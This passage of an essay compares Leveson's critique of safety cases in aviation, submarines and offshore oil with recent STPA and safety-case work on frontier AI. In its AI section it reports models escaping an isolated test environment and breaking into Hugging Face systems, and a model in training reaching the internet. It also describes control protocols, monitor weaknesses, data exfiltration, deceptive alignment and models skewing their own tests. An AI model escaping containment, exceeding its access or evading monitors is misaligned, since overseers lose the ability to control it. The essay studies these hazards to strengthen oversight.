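Leveson's main example of a harmful safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, as writing that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors", missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Leveson told the senators that safety cases had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

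Leveson overstates the investigation's finding when she claims in her slides that it "placed primary responsibility for accident on use of safety cases". In Hopkins's account, the safety case failed to identify the hazards that led to the crash, so it was a missed chance to find an existing danger. A careless hazard analysis would have missed it too. The safety case could still have done harm by reassuring people, and Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. But he proposed reforming them and renaming them "risk cases", not abolishing them.

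Wilkinson calls the Nimrod safety case a "seriously flawed safety case model" and thinks Leveson relies on it too much. Hopkins explains that no outside regulator ever saw the document, and that the people responsible approved it internally at a "customer acceptance conference". The Nimrod is therefore poor evidence about the North Sea regime, in which outside review is central. However, defenders of safety cases can take this reply too far. In a 2010 paper that Hopkins cites, Fitzgerald and Breen attribute the legitimate criticisms of safety case regimes to poor implementation. If every bad safety case is blamed on implementation, no accident could count as evidence against the method.

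Leveson's main example of success without safety cases is SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme that the US Navy created after USS Thresher sank in 1963. Leveson testified that the Navy lost a submarine every two to three years on average before SUBSAFE, and had lost none in the 48 years since. The claim of no losses is wrong, because USS Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. The Scorpion had not received full SUBSAFE certification, so the programme's record is still excellent.

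It is harder to say what the offshore industry should learn from the Navy's submarine program. Wilkinson points out that one organisation runs the submarines, which come in only a few classes, whereas many companies operate offshore facilities of very different designs. He thinks detailed prescription is possible for the submarines because of this uniformity. That is a good objection to copying the Navy's product rules, but a weaker one to copying its process rules, since two very different rigs can go through the same kind of hazard analysis.

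Leveson's broadest claim about the record of safety cases, which Wilkinson quotes from her 2011 paper, is that accident rates had been "much higher" in some of the industries regulated this way, such as offshore oil. Wilkinson found no source for this and says that published North Sea data do not support it. He is right to ask for a source, but his data cannot settle the matter either. The HSE series he cites starts in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, so it has no figures from before then for comparison. Offshore drilling may also be more dangerous than other industries whatever the rules.

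By 2014 Leveson herself was warning against such comparisons. Some people on the mailing list had credited Britain's good occupational safety record to its regulatory system. She replied that the record predated safety cases by at least a century, and that linking countries' accident rates to how they regulate was "dicey at best". The same caution applies to her sentence about offshore oil.

### What the evaluations measured

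Safety cases are hard to evaluate directly because major accidents are rare. HSE commissioned a study, published in 2006, of the British rules for onshore sites with major hazards, which had been in force since 1999. According to Hopkins, the study found "no direct evidence" that the rules were reducing the risk of major accidents. It added that nobody should expect statistically robust evidence of an effect on such rare events. The study therefore does not support safety cases, but it does not show that they are useless.

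Wilkinson complains that Leveson should have quoted more from a 2003 review that the consultancy Vectra wrote for HSE. Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards, mainly because companies had to examine their operations systematically, some for the first time. Views on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefits were worth the cost. Vectra was reviewing literature on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of the regime, so its findings don't measure how many accidents safety cases prevented.

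Opinions are weak evidence that safety cases work. Hopkins falls back on expert opinion, citing Wilkinson's report that nearly all managers at hazardous sites, and most of the workforce, think safety cases have been very successful. Habli and colleagues point out that even in the worst case, producing safety cases gives engineers the impression that the cases are valuable. They also note that the main study of whether safety cases work, which Rinehart and colleagues did for NASA in 2017, relied entirely on published literature and interviews.

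Habli and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, but that this does not show they have no value. Almost no safety activity has better evidence behind it, so the useful question is whether and where a safety case regime works better than the alternatives. This also weakens Leveson's argument. She is right that there is surprisingly little evidence for safety cases, but when Rae and McDermid (2012) compared goal-based with prescriptive regulation in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, they could not say definitively whether the evidence favours either.

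### Who would judge the argument

Leveson complained in 2014 that her critics were ignoring a more practical problem, which was that the US would struggle to find regulators who could evaluate safety arguments and the government was unlikely to pay for enough of them. After her paper appeared, she heard from government employees, company lawyers and engineers, and concluded that some companies promoting safety cases saw them as a way around existing standards and rigorous hazard analysis. Wilkinson replies that safety cases were neither cheap nor easy for North Sea operators, and that Britain adopted them because of the Piper Alpha inquiry, not to please the industry. Both could be right, because a regime that is demanding in Britain could become lax in a country with a weaker regulator.

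Hopkins, a supporter of safety cases, largely agrees with Leveson about what the US lacked. He lists five features that a working regime needs, and judged in 2012 that the US had two of them:

| Feature | In the US, according to Hopkins |
|---|---|
| A framework for managing hazards | Present onshore and offshore |
| Participation by the workforce | Present onshore, developing offshore |
| A duty to make the case to the regulator | Missing |
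| A competent, independent and well-resourced regulator | Missing |
| A general duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable | Missing |

He says all five depend on one another. Regulators have to understand accidents well enough to audit a company's controls and talk to its risk managers as equals, which means paying them much more than usual. The director of the US offshore regulator, meanwhile, said his agency would do "very few audits" itself, so that companies would stay engaged with their own safety.

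Hopkins and Leveson draw opposite conclusions from this. Hopkins wants the US to build the missing parts, although he expected opposition in Congress and thought the White House budget office would demand a cost-benefit analysis that nobody could do for such rare events. Leveson would rather avoid a system that depends so heavily on the regulator's judgement. Her position makes sense if prescription needs less expert review. A summary of the mailing-list debate attributes that view to her but states firmly that all safety assurance needs strong review. She is surely right about simple product rules, since an inspector can measure a rail. Process rules reduce the need for expert review less, because someone still has to tell a thorough hazard analysis from a perfunctory one. Before Macondo, the federal regulator had trouble even with prescriptive rules.

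The argument also may not apply equally to every industry. One contributor to the list accepted that a British-style regime might not work in US oil and gas, but considered the documentation for certifying civil aircraft a kind of safety case, and generally a good one. Aviation is one of Leveson's favourite examples of a safe industry. She could answer that these documents mostly record compliance with prescribed processes, but then the dispute again depends on her narrow definition of a safety case.

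### What the United States did instead

The US did not adopt the commission's proposal. The offshore regulator instead required companies to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), which includes a hazard analysis. A second version of the rule, in force from June 2013, also made them consult their employees. Companies do not have to persuade a regulator with a SEMS before work begins, as they do with a safety case.

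This was closer to Leveson's advice than to Hopkins's, since she had supported requiring such systems. But she had wanted them to be a condition for permits, and the regulator based its rule on Recommended Practice 75, an American Petroleum Institute standard that she had told the senators was weak. The US approach may also differ less from a safety case regime than it seems to, since a 2023 National Academies report found that an existing US review already resembled a safety case.

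Leveson has maintained her view. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, wrote that engineers must stop relying on after-the-fact arguments that a system is safe. They applied this to modern software too, which they consider too large and complex for anyone to assure once it is finished. In a white paper that MIT lists under January 2026, Leveson concentrates on her alternative, a systems approach, which she applies to healthcare and compares with two other schools of safety management, Safety-II and High Reliability Organizations.

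## Leveson's ideas in frontier AI safety

Leveson and Thomas's complaint about modern software applies even more strongly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Developers train these models instead of writing them line by line, so there is no full specification to check their behaviour against. Since 2025 a few researchers have used STPA to look for hazards in how companies deploy them. AI developers and researchers have also taken up safety cases.

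### Three hazard analyses

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses an AI agent that runs experiments on sensitive code inside an AI company that does not know whether it can trust the agent. Mylius took the scenario from a safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues, and so was using STPA to check someone else's safety argument. The sketch belongs to the field of "AI control", where "control" means safeguards that would prevent harm even if the model were trying to cause it, a much narrower sense than Leveson's.

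The controllers in Mylius's model include the developer who gives the agent its tasks, a "blue team" that maintains the safeguards and can shut the agent down, a human auditor, two monitoring models, and the software that passes work between them. Mylius listed 18 hazards and examined one in detail, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company.

Some of the resulting scenarios would be familiar to readers of Leveson's work on oil and chemicals. In one, the blue team detects an attempt to send data out but delays the shutdown because the company wants urgent research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the software orders the agent's memory cleared, but a bug prevents this and the software receives no report of the failure. Its process model is then wrong in much the same way as the Macondo crew's. In a third, an auditor wrongly trusts the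 agent's work for both technical and human reasons, so an analyst who examined the software and the auditor separately could miss the combination.

Mylius concluded that addressing these scenarios would strengthen the safety case. This is a fairly weak test of STPA, since Korbak and colleagues had not meant their sketch to be exhaustive, and no second team applied another method to the same scenario, as one had for the fertiliser plant. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same problems. The practical evidence Mylius cites comes from outside AI safety. Two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to analyse a service's reliability and found defects whose correction "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

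Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) took a more general approach in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean anything from a model's sudden escape from a laboratory to society's gradual dependence on AI. In STAMP's terms, control has been lost when a system that has controls comes to operate outside its safety constraints. Barrett and colleagues modelled a simple control loop during operation and, for each part, wrote prompts to help safety staff ask how the characteristics of AI could make that part inadequate. An AI system can be either the controller in this loop or the thing being controlled. Their example is a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

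By its own account, the work did not fully address systems with several AI agents, controllers that combine people and AI, or models that change their own training. It also left open whether the framework could apply to AI at or above human level, noting that there could be no evidence on this yet.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They based the model on documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on laws such as California's SB 53. Their STPA has three controllers. A safety and security team can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model, a software engineer gives the agent instructions and permissions, and the agent acts on the company's code.

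Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. One of them, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), is a way to look for missing controllers and feedback in a description of how an organisation intends to work. They used it to find four important control actions that the public documents don't assign to anyone in particular, including pausing or restricting a model. The documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment before a full audit, but nobody who can scale it back. The companies may well have such people without saying so publicly.

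The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), covers accidents that arise from normal variation in people's work while every control operates as designed. It assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not suit an agent that deliberately works against the controls.

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and did not confirm that any of the hazards they identified occurs in practice. They expect that other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same documents. A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, and a separate instance grouped them into roughly 30 types. The researchers checked the output but warn that the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

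The three studies are not fully independent evidence for STPA either. Sean Fillingham co-authored the second and third, and both groups thank Mylius for advice.

### Safeguards that fall behind the model

One of the eight hazards in the 2026 study is that safeguards do not match the actual capabilities of the model in use, or the amount it does without human approval. Analysts using STPA derive a constraint by inverting the hazard. They then ask what should happen if the constraint is broken, which gives three requirements here:

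1. The safeguards must always match or exceed what the model can do.
2. If they fall behind, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model to what they can cover.
3. If losses have already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit what it did in the meantime and repair the harm. It may restart the model only after validating the safeguards against the capabilities the model has shown.

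To enforce the first requirement, a controller needs current information about both the model and the safeguards. A model upgrade can immediately make the old information wrong, because the company calibrated its monitoring to the previous model. The safeguards can also weaken without an upgrade. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alarms that have never detected a problem, and receive more code to review without more reviewers. Each change may be reasonable, but together they reduce the margin of safety.

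Testing the model's abilities therefore provides only half the feedback. Carlucci and colleagues also want regular figures on the share of agent activity that monitors cover, the time taken to act on alerts, the volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, they propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

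Good feedback would not satisfy the second requirement unless someone also had the authority to restrict the model, and the public documents do not assign that authority to anyone. An order to restrict it also has to arrive in time. Carlucci and colleagues highlight the case where the safety team stops an agent only after it has produced something harmful, either because the warning was late or because the company's decision procedure was slow.

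Three months later, on 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it 3 minutes later, but the job did not stop until two and a half hours after that. Because most of the delay came after the warning had reached a person, this looks more like a slow decision than missing feedback, although the report does not explain what took so long.

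OpenAI can now cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other problems, a person must decide to give the order, and the 35 seconds don't include the time that decision takes.

These researchers borrow Leveson's methods but do not argue from the Macondo blowout or draw the obvious parallel with the oil industry's earlier move into deeper water. Carlucci and colleagues refer to aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing, and Mylius's examples of CAST investigations include Fukushima and the Boeing 737 Max but not Macondo.

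### What OpenAI requires

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards at three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The company has also introduced safety cases.

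In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trials and scores. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

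Requiring the documentation during training partly answers Leveson's objection to arguments that engineers write after they have built a system, because a bad result could still change how the company trains the model or what it lets the model access.

The kind of evidence needed also changes from stage to stage. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone (the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research. At that stage it therefore depends mainly on containment and monitoring. It has its strongest models continually test the containment, which is the sort of search for contrary evidence that Leveson wants. OpenAI had a strong reason to do this, because in July its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

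After release, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour, across far more users and tasks than it can test in advance. Scale also causes difficulties in research. In one project, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and systems of many agents are among the cases Barrett and colleagues had left for later work.

By the standards of the offshore debate, the weakest point is who judges the safety case. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders test the most capable models before public release, but testing does not give them the power to reject the company's safety case. In this respect the arrangement is closer to the Nimrod's internal approval than to the North Sea regime.

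### Bias in the developer's argument

Steve Barrett, the lead author of the loss-of-control study, had already considered the risk of bias with a different group in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (February 2025). They were concerned that developers arguing that their own systems are safe would reason towards the answer they wanted, and might, for example, choose tests less likely to reveal a dangerous ability.

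This is especially a problem for an "inability argument", which holds that a model is safe because it is too weak to do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. The evidence is the model's failed attempts, but a capable model may also fail if the test is poor, and a reviewer who sees only the scores may not be able to tell why it failed. In most other testing, a developer wants its model to do well and so has a strong incentive to fix a test that understates its ability.

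The February 2025 paper proposed looking for "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim in the safety case might be wrong, and ranking them so that developers investigate the most important ones first. It also used a panel of language models to produce reproducible estimates of confidence in individual claims. Looking for defeaters is an improvement on collecting favourable results, though a developer that does its own ranking can still neglect the most awkward ones. Repeating the panel's estimates shows whether they are stable, but similar language models might all overlook the same thing.

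Carlucci and colleagues describe a related bias in everyday work. When a coding agent submits code with an explanation, the human reviewer tends to check that the code fits the explanation instead of evaluating the code independently. They argue that even careful reviewers are affected, although they did not measure this. A regulator who reads a company's safety case before examining the system is in a similar position. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that a model may influence the tests and monitoring tools that people use to judge it, a hazard with no real counterpart at Macondo.

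Some specialists think that better safety case practice can deal with much of this. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which concerns safety cases in general, recommends that people look for ways a system may be unsafe, let the findings influence its design, and keep using the safety case once the system is in operation. Leveson would presumably welcome all of these practices, whatever she thought of the term "safety case".

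*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies practice from safety-critical industries to frontier AI, which it considers safety-critical in some uses because a failure could kill people. Its case study starts with two hazardous events, one concerning a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other concerning "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. It then covers how a safety case and a risk assessment might address them. Identifying the hazards before anyone argues that the model is safe helps against bias, but it does not guarantee that the list of hazards is complete.

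### Using STPA to write a safety case

Mylius points out that AI companies describe using workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts to find hazards, but do not describe a systematic method. Without one, Mylius argues, a safety case cannot give high assurance that it covers every significant risk. STPA could help to fill that gap by producing a list of scenarios to check the safety case against. The measures that prevent those scenarios can also support the safety case's claims. Mylius also proposes a way to build the structured argument from STPA results.

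For example, a developer might address the hazard of outdated safeguards by claiming in its safety case that its safeguards are adequate for its latest model, with test results as evidence. The 2026 analysis shows that this claim also depends on whether someone tracks how the safeguards change, whether that person or someone else can restrict the model, and whether the restriction would take effect in time. The developer would need evidence for all three. OpenAI's two and a half hours in September would have been strong evidence against the third.

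A regulator could use the two methods together by requiring an STPA first and then asking the company to show how it had dealt with the results. This would reduce the bias and meet much of Leveson's objection, but some bias would remain because the company could still draw the control structure too narrowly.

Mylius thinks STPA would be useful even if companies never produce high-assurance safety cases, because it would help them better understand the risks they were accepting. But the argument for combining STPA with safety cases is still mostly theoretical. A good trial would have an outside team do an STPA of a real deployment before seeing the developer's safety case, then count the serious scenarios the safety case missed.
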